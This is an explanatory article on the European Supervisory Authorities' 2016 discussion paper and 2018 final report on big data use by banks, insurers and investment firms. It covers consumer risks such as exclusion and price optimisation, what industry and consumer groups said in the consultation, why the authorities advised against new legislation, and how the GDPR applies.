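# The European Supervisory Authorities on big data in finance: the 2016 discussion paper and the 2018 final report

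## The 2016 discussion paper and the risks it described

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the three EU bodies that coordinate financial supervision across the member states. The European Banking Authority (EBA) deals with banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) with insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) with investment firms and markets. On 19 December 2016 their Joint Committee published the *Discussion Paper on the Use of Big Data by Financial Institutions*. In it, the ESAs asked how consumers would be affected as banks, insurers and investment firms used larger and more varied data to profile them, set their prices and serve them. The ESAs received 68 responses. In the *Joint Committee Final Report on Big Data*, published in March 2018, they judged new legislation premature.

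### The authorities and their powers

Each ESA monitors financial activities in its own sector, advises the EU institutions and may issue guidelines, which national supervisors must either follow or explain why they do not. The ESAs cannot legislate, which is the role of the European Parliament and the Council. Although the project concerned the use of personal data, they also cannot tell firms how to read data protection law. Data protection authorities oversee the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. In paragraph 56 of the final report, the Joint Committee of the ESAs accepted that it could not give opinions on how to interpret, apply or enforce the GDPR.

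The ESAs work on matters that cross their sectors through the Joint Committee. According to ESMA's *Joint Committee* page, the chairs of the three authorities sit on the committee, and the European Commission is among the observers. The committee's discussion papers are not binding, and the ESAs called the contents of the 2016 paper a preliminary, high-level assessment.

The ESAs could draw on earlier work. In May 2016 the European Banking Authority's *Discussion Paper on innovative uses of consumer data by financial institutions* (2016) had covered similar topics for banking alone, and in September the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Call for Inputs on Big Data in retail general insurance* (2016) had covered motor and home insurance. The ESAs also cited, in four footnotes, a June 2016 paper by the Financial Services User Group, a panel that advised the Commission on behalf of consumers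 and other users of finance.

### What the ESAs meant by Big Data

The definition came from a 2014 Commission communication and uses three "Vs". Volume means a large and fast-growing amount of data, much of it from sensors, social media and financial markets. Variety means that a firm combines different sources and formats, such as an address database with emails, pictures or video. Velocity means how fast new data appears and how fast firms process it. In paragraph 2, the Joint Committee of the ESAs added analysis of the data to the definition, whether that analysis describes the past, predicts what a customer will do or recommends an action.

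Paragraph 3 of the discussion paper excludes traditional data mining on small, static data sets. It also excludes tools that recommend a transaction based only on a customer's answers to questions, as much of the automated investment advice sold at the time did. Such a tool is within scope if it also draws on other sources and so fits the three Vs.

Some uses of Big Data were already routine by 2016. Insurers priced motor policies using data from telematics boxes, which are devices in the car that record how someone drives. Banks used payment data to judge creditworthiness, and some investment funds traded on satellite images. The ESAs could not say how common these uses were, and acknowledged in paragraph 14 that there were no clear statistics on how many EU firms used Big Data.

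### The benefits

Most of the benefits come from granular segmentation, the sorting of customers into ever smaller groups by risk or behaviour, each with its own offer or price. An insurer that knows more about its policyholders can charge the low-risk ones less, and a bank that can judge the risk of a loan more accurately can offer some borrowers better terms. Some people who could not get cover before might now get it. In the example in paragraph 37, an insurer that rates by postcode treats every house in a flood-prone district alike, but satellite images or heat maps let it identify the houses that are unlikely to flood and offer them cover.

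Other benefits do not depend on segmenting customers. Firms could match card transactions against claims databases, tax data and location data to catch fraud earlier, or search social media for criminals who misuse the firm's name. Advice could become cheaper because software would do work that human advisers did, and advisers could keep checking, at little extra cost, whether a portfolio still suited a client. Consumers might get a clearer view of their spending, although the ESAs noted that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, feared budget-warning apps would encourage people to spend right up to the alert.

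The Joint Committee of the ESAs qualified the benefits in a footnote, stating that all of them assume tools that are technically robust and do what their designers intended. In paragraph 63, it also described firms passing some of their savings on to customers "in competitive markets", which leaves open whether they would do so in other markets.

### Segmentation and exclusion

The Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Big Data* (2016), a plain-language companion published the same day, puts three concerns at the top: access to products, fair pricing, and errors in the data or the algorithms. Access, listed first, is the reverse side of the flood example.

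The Financial Conduct Authority had explained that an insurer pools customers who are similarly likely to claim and sets the premium by the pool's average risk. Each extra rating factor lets the insurer split the pool further, so safer customers pay less, riskier customers pay more, and the insurer may stop serving the riskiest. One firm told the regulator that its pricing model had grown from about 15 factors in the 1990s to more than 100.

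The same flood map can therefore help one house get insurance and cause another nearby to lose it. In paragraph 38, the ESAs made the same point about earthquakes and crime. They added that several member states require homeowners and tenants to have household insurance, so people who lose cover may face consequences beyond having to bear their own losses. Some borrowers could also get worse mortgage terms in the same way. As an example of a public remedy, the ESAs pointed to Flood Re, a British scheme that lowers the cost of insurance in flood-prone areas.

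The European Supervisory Authorities also suggested that individual risk profiles could weaken solidarity and risk pooling in insurance, but these are different things. As the UK's Financial Conduct Authority observed, pooling remains even when premiums perfectly match risk, because a driver who writes off a car still collects far more than that year's premium, and drivers who made no claim pay the difference. Individual pricing does reduce solidarity, in the sense of the subsidy from people with low expected claims to people with high ones. Whether to keep that subsidy is a social choice, which the Financial Conduct Authority thought government should make.

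The available evidence on whether exclusion was already happening was mostly reassuring. The Financial Conduct Authority examined roughly 30 million enquiries at two price comparison websites over five years and found that the spread of premiums had not widened for motor or home insurance. Fewer than 2% of motor enquiries returned fewer than five quotes. Older and disabled customers received about 80% as many quotes as everyone else. However, the data covered only one sales channel in one country and could not show whether particular insurers had begun turning people away.

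People can also be excluded because firms have too little data about them. In paragraph 41, the Joint Committee of the ESAs described people who do not use connected devices or social media, so an algorithm trained on such data misjudges or overlooks them. Older people are the obvious example. Others fit into no cluster because they are statistical outliers or refuse to share their information, and they may get no offer or an unsuitable one. Three insurers told the British regulator that such customers might not get the best price, while other respondents expected little effect. Some people may also feel unable to refuse. In a 2015 Eurobarometer survey that the ESAs cited, 71% of Europeans felt they had no alternative to disclosing personal information if they wanted products or services.

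### Price optimisation and claims optimisation

In price optimisation, a firm charges customers of equal risk or cost different prices according to how likely they are to pay more or to switch provider. Segmentation by risk at least ties the price to what a customer costs the firm.

In an example with invented figures, Anna and Ben drive the same model of car equally well. The insurer expects each to cost it €340 a year, made up of €300 in claims and €40 in expenses. Pricing by risk, it adds a margin of €40 and charges both €380. Then it starts to estimate how likely each is to renew at different prices. Anna compares offers every autumn, while Ben has let his policy roll over for eight years.

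| Renewal price | Profit if the customer renews | Anna's chance of renewing | Expected profit on Anna | Ben's chance of renewing | Expected profit on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €360 | €20 | 90% | €18 | 97% | €19.40 |
| €380 | €40 | 40% | €16 | 95% | €38 |
| €440 | €100 | 5% | €5 | 90% | €90 |

Of these prices, €360 earns the insurer the most from Anna and €440 earns it the most from Ben. Ben now pays €80 more than Anna for the same cover, although neither has become a better or worse driver. The insurer's expected profit on the pair has doubled from €54 to €108.

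Firms did this long before Big Data, using cruder signals such as how long a customer had held a policy. In paragraph 40, the Joint Committee of the ESAs argued that behavioural data could make the practice easier, and that it could persist even in markets with many firms. The committee said that exploiting consumers' loyalty, inertia or ability to pay more would not treat them fairly.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which the ESAs cited on this point, was less sure. It noted that many markets charge different prices for reasons other than cost, and that some customers buy only because they get the lower price. Anna, for example, is €20 better off. The regulator was more concerned when those who pay more tend to be older or vulnerable. American insurance regulators had gone further. In 2015 their national association advised that rates should not depend on a customer's sensitivity to price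 or tendency to shop around, and some states had banned such factors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an insurer sets premiums partly on customers' sensitivity to price. Customers see only their own quotes. Income and credit ratings help to predict both claims and price sensitivity, and the models' output does not show how much of a premium is due to each. British insurers disclosed little when the regulator asked about the practice, although one firm revised its non-risk pricing daily and its risk model only monthly.

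Paragraph 68 applies the same logic to insurance claims. An insurer could use a claimant's past claims or social media posts to predict how likely the claimant is to accept an offer, and base the offer on that prediction instead of the fair value of the claim. The ESAs thought this could breach the duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests, but they did not present a documented case of it. The nearest real instance came from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority heard of a firm that checked a customer's social media feed for negative comments, to judge whether the customer was likely to stay, before it decided the outcome of the customer's complaint.

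### Choosing and challenging

Customers should be able to protect themselves to some extent from these risks by staying informed and shopping around. Several of the remaining risks concern how Big Data could make this harder.

One risk described in the discussion paper is that customers may mistake a targeted offer for advice. When a bank proposes a product that seems to fit a customer's life, the customer may reasonably suppose that someone has assessed it as suitable. The bank, however, regards the offer as marketing, which does not bring the legal protections that advice does. In a footnote to paragraph 43, the Joint Committee of the ESAs explained that under EU investment law a recommendation can count as advice, whatever the firm calls it, if the way it is presented would lead a reasonable observer to think that it reflects the client's circumstances. A firm could therefore give regulated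 advice without meaning to. Paragraph 44 describes a related risk that firms may put pressure on customers. For example, a financial group might use data from one business line to push products from another, or offer a discount just as a customer is about to leave.

Personalisation also makes offers harder to compare (paragraph 42). Two motor policies priced on mileage, average speed and the frequency of hard braking may cost a given driver quite different amounts, and the driver cannot tell from a list price which is cheaper. Personalisation therefore worked against much recent EU financial law, which aimed to make products easier to compare.

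Paragraphs 54 to 57 cover opacity. The ESAs quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had warned of people "subject to decisions that they do not understand and have no control over". A customer who is refused a loan can dispute a wrong address or a debt already repaid, but disputing a prediction about future behaviour is much harder. The customer would need to know which data the bank used, what the algorithm ignored and why the data was relevant. Many will not know that the firm used the data at all, because they agreed to it in terms and conditions they never read. The ESAs added that firms could use what they learn about people's biases to nudge them towards choices that profit the firm, and asked how much oversight regulators had of the algorithms.

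### Errors, shared data and conformity

According to paragraph 58, errors and biases can enter at almost every stage, from the choice of data to the logic of the algorithm. It gives the example of a tool that assumes interest rates will always be low. The tool's recommendations could look sensible for years while being wrong for the people who follow them, and they would go uncorrected if neither the customer nor the firm suspected a mismatch. In paragraph 64, the Joint Committee of the ESAs attributed some of these problems to staffing, since programmers may build a tool without financial specialists, or financial specialists may build one without programmers.

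If many firms buy data from the same few providers or build on similar algorithms, one flaw reaches all of their customers at once and becomes a problem for the market. Paragraph 59 describes large numbers of consumers transacting in the same way in the same products, with losses and complaints on a similar scale. This is the only consumer risk in the document that grows as more firms adopt the technology, even if each firm behaves responsibly.

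The ESAs dealt more briefly with security and liability. Thieves might re-identify people from data a firm had anonymized, and a customer harmed by a tool that several companies had built and supplied with data might not know which of them to hold responsible.

The discussion paper also described the risk that big data could pressure people to conform. Insurers can reward people for exercising or driving carefully, which the ESAs listed as a possible benefit. But in paragraph 73 they cited a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy watchdog, that people who need a loan or insurance may start to avoid certain behaviour, neighbourhoods or contact with certain people for fear of departing from the statistical norm. This harm can occur even if no firm penalises such things, as long as people believe that one might.

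### The consultation questions

The discussion paper used "could" and "may" throughout its list of risks. In Question 9, the European Supervisory Authorities therefore asked respondents whether they had seen any of these risks cause harm, and which might still develop. The paper had 23 questions, ranging from the definition of Big Data to the success factors for a Big Data strategy, and responses were due by 17 March 2017.

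Three of the paper's questions were central. In question 10, the Joint Committee of the ESAs asked whether the existing rules dealt adequately with the risks, given that technology keeps changing and that some of the rules, including the GDPR, were not written for finance. It also asked whether consumers needed further regulation to preserve their rights. Question 12, on price and claims optimisation, was whether firms' ability to predict who will shop around, complain or accept a settlement offer could compromise their obligation to treat customers fairly. In question 14, the Committee asked whether there was merit in prohibiting Big Data for certain products, certain customers or in any other circumstances. This was a notably open question to put to the industry, since the ESAs could not themselves legislate. In question 7, by contrast, the Committee invited firms to name rules that hindered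 them without good reason.

The discussion paper rarely mentions artificial intelligence. In a footnote to the section on data protection, it notes that a consumer's right to know the logic behind an automated decision matters more where a firm uses machine learning. In another footnote, it cites a survey in which 58% of hedge fund managers expected AI to have a medium to high impact on their sector within five years. In paragraph 79, the last, it predicts that AI and machine learning will multiply firms' capacity to collect and analyse data, for instance through conversations between software and customers. In question 22, it asks respondents how they see the development of "artificial intelligence or blockchain technology" in connection with Big Data.

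## What industry and consumer groups answered in 2017

### Who answered

ESMA's *Joint Committee Discussion Paper on the Use of Big Data* page names 52 of the 68 respondents. The other 16 probably asked for confidentiality, which the Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities offered on the consultation form. The 52 came from the following kinds of organisation:

| Kind of organisation | Responses |
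|---|---|
| Banks, lenders and their associations | 14 |
| Insurers and their associations | 8 |
| Asset managers and their associations | 4 |
| Associations of financial advisers and intermediaries | 4 |
| Bodies representing both banks and insurers | 2 |
| Technology, data and market infrastructure organisations | 4 |
| Stakeholder groups of the ESAs | 4 |
| Consumer bodies | 4 |
| Actuarial associations | 3 |
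| Trade unions | 2 |
| Other public authorities | 2 |
| Think tanks | 1 |

The financial industry and its associations, in the first five rows, sent 32 responses, while consumer bodies sent four. These were *Big Data & Financial Services* (2017) from BEUC, an umbrella for national consumer organisations; *Families Europe* (2017) from COFACE, a federation of family associations; a letter from the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2017), which advises the UK's Financial Conduct Authority; and a letter from the Swedish Consumer Agency. ESMA lists BEUC and COFACE under "Others", with IBM, and the Swedish agency and the British panel under government, which obscures how few consumer bodies responded.

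Consumer representatives also sit alongside industry and academics on the ESAs' stakeholder groups, the standing panels that advise the authorities. The banking, insurance and securities groups recorded some of their members' disagreements.

### Whether finance needed new rules

Industry groups mainly argued that existing law covered the risks and that nobody had shown harm. The German Insurance Association noted that the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) obliges insurers to treat customers fairly, and that Solvency II, the EU's prudential regime for insurers, covers internal controls, outsourcing and cyber risk. The association had seen no sign of harm to any group of customers in Germany. AFME and BBA, two associations of investment and commercial banks, called the risks "foreseeable and manageable" in their *BBA / AFME joint response to the ESAs' Discussion Paper* (2017) and complained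 that public debate dwelt on hypothetical harms. FECIF (2017), a federation of financial advisers, shared the ESAs' concerns about privacy but feared that uncritical rule-following already made it harder to serve clients.

Banks also worried about competition from technology companies. The European Banking Federation (EBF 2017) wanted "same services/risks, same rules" for every company and opposed instruments that would apply only to finance. AFME and BBA's members expected EU payments law and the GDPR to give outsiders access to bank customers' data without making those outsiders follow the capital and conduct rules that banks face. This is a good argument against rules that bind only banks and insurers, but not against a rule for everyone who sells a financial product.

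The UK's data protection authority, which had no commercial stake in the answer, also thought that data protection law "still works in a big data world" (ICO, 2017). The GDPR would make firms document their processing, assess the risks of large data projects in advance and explain the logic of automated decisions. Authorities could block dangerous projects and fine offenders.

BEUC agreed that the GDPR's principles were good, but wanted guidance on what they meant in retail finance. It said, for instance, that a bank should not be able to force customers to let it share or sell their data, and should tell them when it uses data they did not supply. BEUC also asked the ESAs to investigate which types of data should require explicit consent, which types worked against the interests of consumers or society, and which types firms should not use at all on ethical grounds.

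COFACE expected several GDPR rights to fail in practice. A borrower who objects to data processing cannot stop it, because EU credit law requires the lender to check creditworthiness. A right to human intervention may mean only that an employee approves whatever the algorithm decided. Even the right to take one's data elsewhere could hurt consumers. Belgium had restricted access to its public credit register, so intermediaries without access told customers to bring a printout. COFACE therefore wanted data rights that consumers could not waive, and public bodies with the power to audit algorithms and ban products.

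Several industry respondents also doubted that the GDPR suited Big Data. AFME and BBA described a "chicken or egg" problem, in which a bank must tell customers the purpose of the processing before it has analysed the data to find out what it is useful for. The German Insurance Association suggested checking that the limits on automated decisions did not hinder insurers. These respondents used the GDPR to argue against further rules while questioning some of its provisions that protect consumers most.

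Castro and Wallace (2017), in *Comments to the ESAs' discussion paper on big data in financial institutions*, objected to one of those provisions, the right to an explanation, on different grounds. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Brussels and Washington, they argued that it would cost firms a lot and do little to reduce bias. An explanation of one refused loan cannot show whether the lender refuses members of an ethnic minority more often than others with the same income. They wanted regulators to compare outcomes across groups instead.

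In *On the Use of Big Data by Financial Institutions*, the EBA's own advisers in its Banking Stakeholder Group also saw no need for further regulation while research had not shown clear detriment, but they asked the ESAs to keep the option open. The Financial Services Consumer Panel said that consumer organisations lacked the Big Data skills to challenge firms' own evidence, which is a reason to treat the lack of evidence of detriment with caution.

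The panel was more worried about enforcement than about gaps in the law, and criticised the ESAs for not discussing it. It cited a survey of 2,044 people by StepChange, a British debt charity, in which 59% had received a call from a high-cost lender or a fee-charging debt company within a year. A third of a sample of the charity's own clients, who were already in serious debt, received such offers of credit every week. StepChange partly blamed how easily firms could collect and share personal data for marketing. Data protection law was already in force at the time, which supports the panel's view that rules achieve little without enforcement.

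The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (2017), which advises ESMA, imagined two investors with similar wealth and tolerance for risk. An algorithm detects that one of them tends to trade often and recommends a different product to that investor, because frequent trading earns the provider more. Unlike business travellers, who pay an airline extra for a flight they wanted anyway, this investor ends up trading more than is useful. The group considered that EU investment law, which requires firms to act in their clients' best interests, already covered such cases. It wanted supervisors to look for breaches of that law, examining the algorithms closely if necessary, rather than regulate the analytics as such.

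The group recommended that firms show their models to supervisors but not to the market, except where the GDPR required more. It argued that publishing the models would discourage investment in good ones and let other traders exploit them. Some members disagreed and asked for guidance to make the right to know the logic of automated decisions effective.

### Whether to ban some data or uses

BEUC suggested that regulators could prohibit particular inputs that are likely to harm consumers. Its examples were a driver's marital status in pricing car insurance, a borrower's social media data in judging creditworthiness, some inputs to health insurance, and any input that leads to price optimisation.

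There were precedents for excluding a factor even if it predicts risk. BEUC and COFACE both cited the *Test-Achats* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums. In the United States, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office had just warned that pricing by marital status could harm consumers, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *FIO Highlights Need for More Scrutiny of Insurance Industry Practices* (2016).

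Some of what BEUC wanted to prohibit may already have been unlawful. The GDPR allows firms to process only data that is relevant and necessary for their purpose, and the ICO asked whether everything a person posts on social media is relevant to their risk of a car accident. The ICO added that an insurer does not have a legal basis to use a post just because it is public, and that people may write posts to influence a decision. COFACE pointed out that lenders disagreed about what new kinds of data meant, since one start-up had classed gambling as a good sign in a borrower and another as a bad one.

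BEUC's evidence on price optimisation came from the United States. It reported that over 50% of large insurers there took shopping habits or tolerance for price changes into account, and that 15 states had banned or restricted the practice. It cited the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on Protection of Insurance Consumers and Access to Insurance* (2016) for the restrictions. EIOPA's advisers, the Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group, used the same Treasury report in their *IRSG Opinion on the Use of Big Data by Financial Institutions* (2017) for the broader claim that half of large insurers priced on at least one of a range of non-traditional factors, such as online behaviour or social media metrics.

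Other estimates were lower. COFACE cited a study that put the share at over a quarter of insurers. *Price optimization* (2017), a trade article in PropertyCasualty360, reports that in 2013 Earnix found 26% of North American insurers used price optimisation, while Willis Towers Watson found 12% in personal lines and none in commercial lines. Both companies sell price optimisation software. BEUC's figure may be compatible with these because it covers only large insurers, which can more easily afford such tools. All of these numbers are rough because the definition is so loose, and none of them is about Europe. The closest European evidence was the Financial Services Consumer Panel's remark that firms already won customers with low premiums and then raised them every year for those who stayed, which is the older form of the practice.

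Opponents of bans thought them unnecessary and hard to define. The German Insurance Association expected some insurers to compete for customers by asking for less data. Castro and Wallace compared a ban on Big Data to forbidding banks to use anything more sophisticated than an abacus. They suggested protecting vulnerable people individually, for example by letting the next of kin of someone with diminished responsibility void a purchase that resulted from targeted advertising.

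In response to the ESAs' question about bans, the EBA Banking Stakeholder Group first called a prohibition "baseless or arbitrary" for lack of evidence, then listed parameters that regulators might prohibit, including marital status in car insurance or credit assessments and parameters that trigger price optimisation. The list repeats BEUC's almost word for word, but omits social media data and extends the point about marital status to credit. The group had compiled its response from members' comments, so the list most likely came from its consumer members and adds little independent support to BEUC's proposal.

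The banking group also had few concerns about charging different customers different prices. It wanted supervisors to judge such practices case by case, and suggested that prices based on better information might come closer to perfect competition. That is plausible when the information is about risk, but wrong for price optimisation, because under perfect competition two customers who cost the same to serve would pay the same.

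EIOPA's advisers saw no clear need for bans either, but were willing to consider them if particular parameters proved harmful. The Financial Services Consumer Panel saw merit in prohibiting artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services if supervisors could not provide proper oversight and enforcement. This went well beyond BEUC's list of inputs.

### Whether finer pricing includes or excludes people

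According to the German Insurance Association, insurers usually cover more people as they learn more about a risk. When they know little, they add a safety margin to the premium or refuse the applicant. German term life insurers used to refuse a significant share of applicants with serious illnesses, but by 2017 they refused only 1–2% because of elevated risk. Some people with HIV could get life cover, and patients with early-stage skin cancer could insure against death or being unable to work. But these gains came from medical progress and ordinary actuarial statistics, so they are not evidence that data on people's shopping or driving would also widen cover.

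The association rejected the ESAs' concern about flood insurance. It cited a 2016 survey in which a statistically insignificant number of homeowners in flood-prone areas could not get cover. However, its assurance that premiums would remain affordable depended on public flood defences and on homeowners taking their own precautions.

Castro and Wallace disputed that exclusion was a risk. They argued that more accurate refusals benefit society, because everyone else pays when an insurer or lender accepts someone by mistake. Better data could also free people from crude categories such as postcode or age, so that a careful young driver would not have to pay for other young drivers' accidents.

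This argument depends on the idea that people should pay according to their own risk, which COFACE did not accept. It wanted low-risk customers to subsidise high-risk ones, because data about behaviour leaves out the upbringing, advertising and environment that shaped it. Under risk-based pricing, a family whose home became more likely to flood would pay more because of climate change it had done little to cause. COFACE preferred simple limits on individual pricing, such as caps on interest rates, although it recognised that a lender under a cap might refuse risky borrowers instead of subsidising them. The German Insurance Association held that premiums which ignore risk encourage carelessness and raise costs for everyone. It accepted that finer pricing would make some people pay more, but saw a social problem only if they lost access to affordable cover. The two sides disagreed more about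 what was fair than about what would happen, and better evidence would not settle the question of fairness.

BEUC reported that its Dutch member, Consumentenbond, had already received complaints from people whom insurers had turned away, often on questionable grounds such as a "bad" postcode. A postcode is the kind of crude factor that Castro and Wallace expected better data to replace, so these complaints do not show that finer data makes exclusion worse.

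BEUC's other Dutch evidence is more useful because it concerns a product people could buy. Consumentenbond compared pay-as-you-drive car insurance, in which the insurer tracks how the customer drives, with traditional policies. The tracked policies started at substantially higher premiums, which exemplary driving could reduce by up to 35%. Drivers with a fair but ordinary record were mostly better off with a traditional policy. Young and old drivers could sometimes save, but insurers set age limits that excluded many of them. Insurers also collected data they did not need to calculate the premium.

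The value of a rebate of up to 35% depends on the starting price, which BEUC did not give. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary policy costs €500 and the tracked one starts at €625. A driver then needs a 20% rebate to match the ordinary price, and the full 35% brings the premium to about €406, a saving of 19% on the ordinary policy. A driver who earns less than 20% pays more than the ordinary price and also gives up privacy.

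Customers who refuse tracking may also pay more. In EIOPA's Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group, industry members argued that these customers must accept losing discounts, because insurers find their risks harder to assess. Consumer members wanted insurers to be required to get explicit consent before using Big Data to set premiums, and thought limits on individual pricing might be necessary. Industry members wanted no new measures for now.

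The case for accurate pricing also depends on accurate data. The Financial Services Consumer Panel cited research by Which?, a British consumer organisation. A third of the 81 volunteers, who had ordered their files from all three UK credit reference agencies, found something they disputed. In an American study, 20% of traditional credit reports contained errors, and about a quarter of the errors lowered the person's score, affecting roughly one report in twenty. Over two-thirds of newer Big Data reports contained inaccuracies, though some were as minor as a wrong email address.

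### Whether personalisation helps or hinders comparison

BEUC shared the ESAs' concern that personalised offers would be harder to compare. The German Insurance Association said they would not be, as long as customers still received a standardised offer alongside the customised one, with information in the format required by law.

Castro and Wallace thought that Big Data could make comparison easier. People already struggle to apply general terms to their own circumstances, and a comparison website could do this for them if it had their data. Their argument relied on the GDPR's right to data portability and on firms publishing their fees and terms in a format that software can read. Although they opposed bans and called the existing rules excessive, they were willing to let regulators impose such standards.

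The EBA Banking Stakeholder Group again argued both sides. It expected comparison sites to improve comparability, but found it "difficult to imagine" how they would work if every firm's product were unique. The Financial Services Consumer Panel thought consumers would end up leaving the choice to such sites, which have marketing costs to recover and may favour the firms that pay them commission. Like Castro and Wallace, it wanted firms to release much more information about their products.

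Published terms would help comparison sites compare ordinary loans or savings accounts. For a car policy that tracks driving, a site would also need the customer's driving data and the insurer's formula, and even these may not be enough. One of the Dutch insurers based its rebate partly on how a customer drove compared with its other policyholders, so nobody could have worked out the price in advance.

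## The 2018 final report and why it advised against new legislation

On 15 March 2018, a year after the consultation closed, the Joint Committee of the ESAs published its final report and advised that new legislation on Big Data "would be premature". It argued that the benefits currently outweighed the risks and that there was little evidence of harm. It added that some of the risks lay outside the ESAs' mandate, that existing law already dealt with many of the others, and that several of the relevant laws were still too new to tell how well they worked.

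### Whether the benefits outweighed the risks

The claim that the benefits "currently outweigh" the risks comes from the European Supervisory Authorities' press release, *ESAs weigh benefits and risks of Big Data* (2018), and the summary on EIOPA's website, not from the report itself. In paragraph 101 of the report, the Joint Committee of the ESAs wrote more cautiously that most stakeholders saw potential for better products and services, "provided that the key risks are adequately addressed". This describes the respondents' opinion, and most of the published responses came from the financial industry.

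The ESAs did not measure the benefits or the risks. Some of the benefits that respondents had seen in practice were modest, such as faster answers to customers and regulators. Several respondents added that firms would pass on their savings only if competition was effective, and they thought it often was not. The ESAs gave less weight to risks that had not yet materialised, but did not treat unrealised benefits the same way.

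Even if the benefits of Big Data as a whole outweigh the risks, some uses may still need new rules. A ban on price optimisation would not stop banks from using card data to detect fraud, so the value of fraud detection is no reason to allow price optimisation. To show that no new rules were needed, the ESAs would have had to weigh each practice separately.

### How much the lack of evidence shows

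According to paragraph 13, many respondents worried that finer segmentation would affect prices, access and comparability, but there was "limited evidence of such risks materialising". Most respondents thought the evidence too weak to justify more regulation.

Finding no harm in a consultation is more reassuring if the consultation was likely to uncover any harm that existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a practice harms many customers, and the consultation never raises a false alarm. If it would uncover such harm nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would uncover the harm only two times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 44%.

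Price optimisation is closer to the second case because outsiders can hardly observe it. The ESAs had noted in a footnote to the discussion paper that some firms might not disclose their use of Big Data, for fear of damaging their reputation or alerting competitors. Exclusion is easier to detect. The Financial Conduct Authority had looked for it in millions of British insurance enquiries and found little, so the lack of evidence of exclusion is more informative.

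The ESAs relied largely on firms to report harm that those firms might be causing, and on consumer groups that could not see how firms set prices. Paragraph 47 mentions other "gathered evidence" but does not describe it. Weak evidence is a reasonable argument against legislating, because lawmakers cannot write a narrow rule against harmful practices without knowing which ones they are. It is also a reason for supervisors to collect data from firms.

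### Mandate and timing

In paragraph 102, the Joint Committee of the ESAs noted that some of the risks were beyond its mandate, and that laws on data protection, cybersecurity and consumer protection were better suited to dealing with them. This explains why the ESAs left questions about personal data to other authorities, but not why the EU should not legislate, since the Parliament and the Council can change any of these laws. Pricing, product design and financial advice were also well within the ESAs' field.

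The argument about timing is the strongest of the five. The GDPR would start to apply ten weeks after the final report. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and PSD2, its law on payments, had applied only since January. Lawmakers adding new rules in the spring of 2018 would have had to guess where these laws left gaps.

However, waiting helps only with risks that the new laws address. The GDPR governs how firms use personal data, but it does not limit their profit margins. The insurer in the earlier example could probably comply with the GDPR and still charge Ben €80 more than Anna.

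The European Banking Authority had already put off the question once. According to Financial Institutions News' *EBA publishes consumer data usage report* (2017), in July 2017 it hoped that new legislation would protect consumers and left the risks of Big Data to the joint work with ESMA and EIOPA. The joint work led to another postponement. The ESAs labelled their conclusions "preliminary" but did not set a date for reviewing them or describe what evidence would change their minds.

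### Which rules cover which risks

The ESAs' case for relying on existing law rested on technology neutrality, the principle that the same activity falls under the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. An insurer must treat its customers fairly whether an employee or an algorithm sets the premium. The ESAs acknowledged that lawmakers had not designed these rules with Big Data in mind. The main rules they cited match the risks as follows:

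| Risk | Rule | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reuse of personal data | GDPR, purpose limitation | Specify the purpose and keep later uses compatible with it |
| Wrong or irrelevant data | GDPR, accuracy and data minimisation | Keep data accurate and use only what is necessary |
| Opaque automated decisions | GDPR, access rights and Article 22 | Give information about the logic and, in some cases, let the customer contest the decision |
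| Manipulative marketing | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Avoid misleading or aggressive practices, such as persistent unwanted calls |
| Unfair treatment through profiling | Duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally | Set up procedures that promote fair and non-discriminatory treatment |
| Unsuitable products | Product governance | Define a target market and check that products meet its needs |
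| Tools that favour the firm | Conflict-of-interest rules | Identify, prevent and manage the conflicts |
| Decisions that are hard to reconstruct | Record-keeping | Keep records and give them to supervisors on request |
| Failures by outside suppliers | Outsourcing rules | Remain fully responsible and preserve internal control |
| Cyberattacks | Directive on network and information security | Secure critical systems and report serious incidents |

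Some of these rules are specific. For example, a bank that breaks financial rules cannot blame a data vendor, even if several suppliers contributed to the failure. The ESAs also noted that firms may not use data collected for money-laundering checks for commercial purposes. Some respondents had feared that firms would use those checks as a "smokescreen" for gathering marketing data.

The duty to act fairly is much vaguer. In 2016 the ESAs wrote that exploiting customers' loyalty or inertia would be unfair. In the final report, they stressed that fairness was particularly important in profiling, but they did not repeat their 2016 judgement or decide whether price optimisation breaches the duty. The provisions they cited for the duty cover investments, funds, insurance distribution and mortgages, but not ordinary consumer loans or payment accounts. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive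 covers those loans and accounts, but a supervisor would have to show that a practice was contrary to professional diligence and likely to distort consumers' behaviour.

### What the GDPR provides

The ESAs wanted the report to make consumers more aware of their rights, but their summary of the GDPR does not always match the law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

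Paragraph 112 presents consent as a requirement for processing personal data and cites Article 6(1), but that article lists six grounds, any one of which is enough. They are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the firm or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override those interests. The ESAs corrected this two paragraphs later by noting that consent is not the only ground. The discussion paper was clearer, since it described consent as required only "in principle" and gave alternatives in the same sentence.

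Refusing consent does not always stop a firm from using a customer's data. An insurer that needs a driver's mileage to price a pay-per-mile policy can rely on the contract instead of consent. If a firm relies on its legitimate interests, the customer may object under Article 21, and the firm must generally stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right to object does not cover processing based on a contract. Customers can always stop a firm from using their data for direct marketing.

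Under Article 5, firms must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. A bank that wants to reuse payment data for insurance pricing without consent must consider, among other things, how closely the two purposes are linked and how the reuse would affect the customer. Firms must also limit data to what is "necessary". The final report instead uses "not excessive", the weaker phrase the ESAs had used in 2016 to describe the older law.

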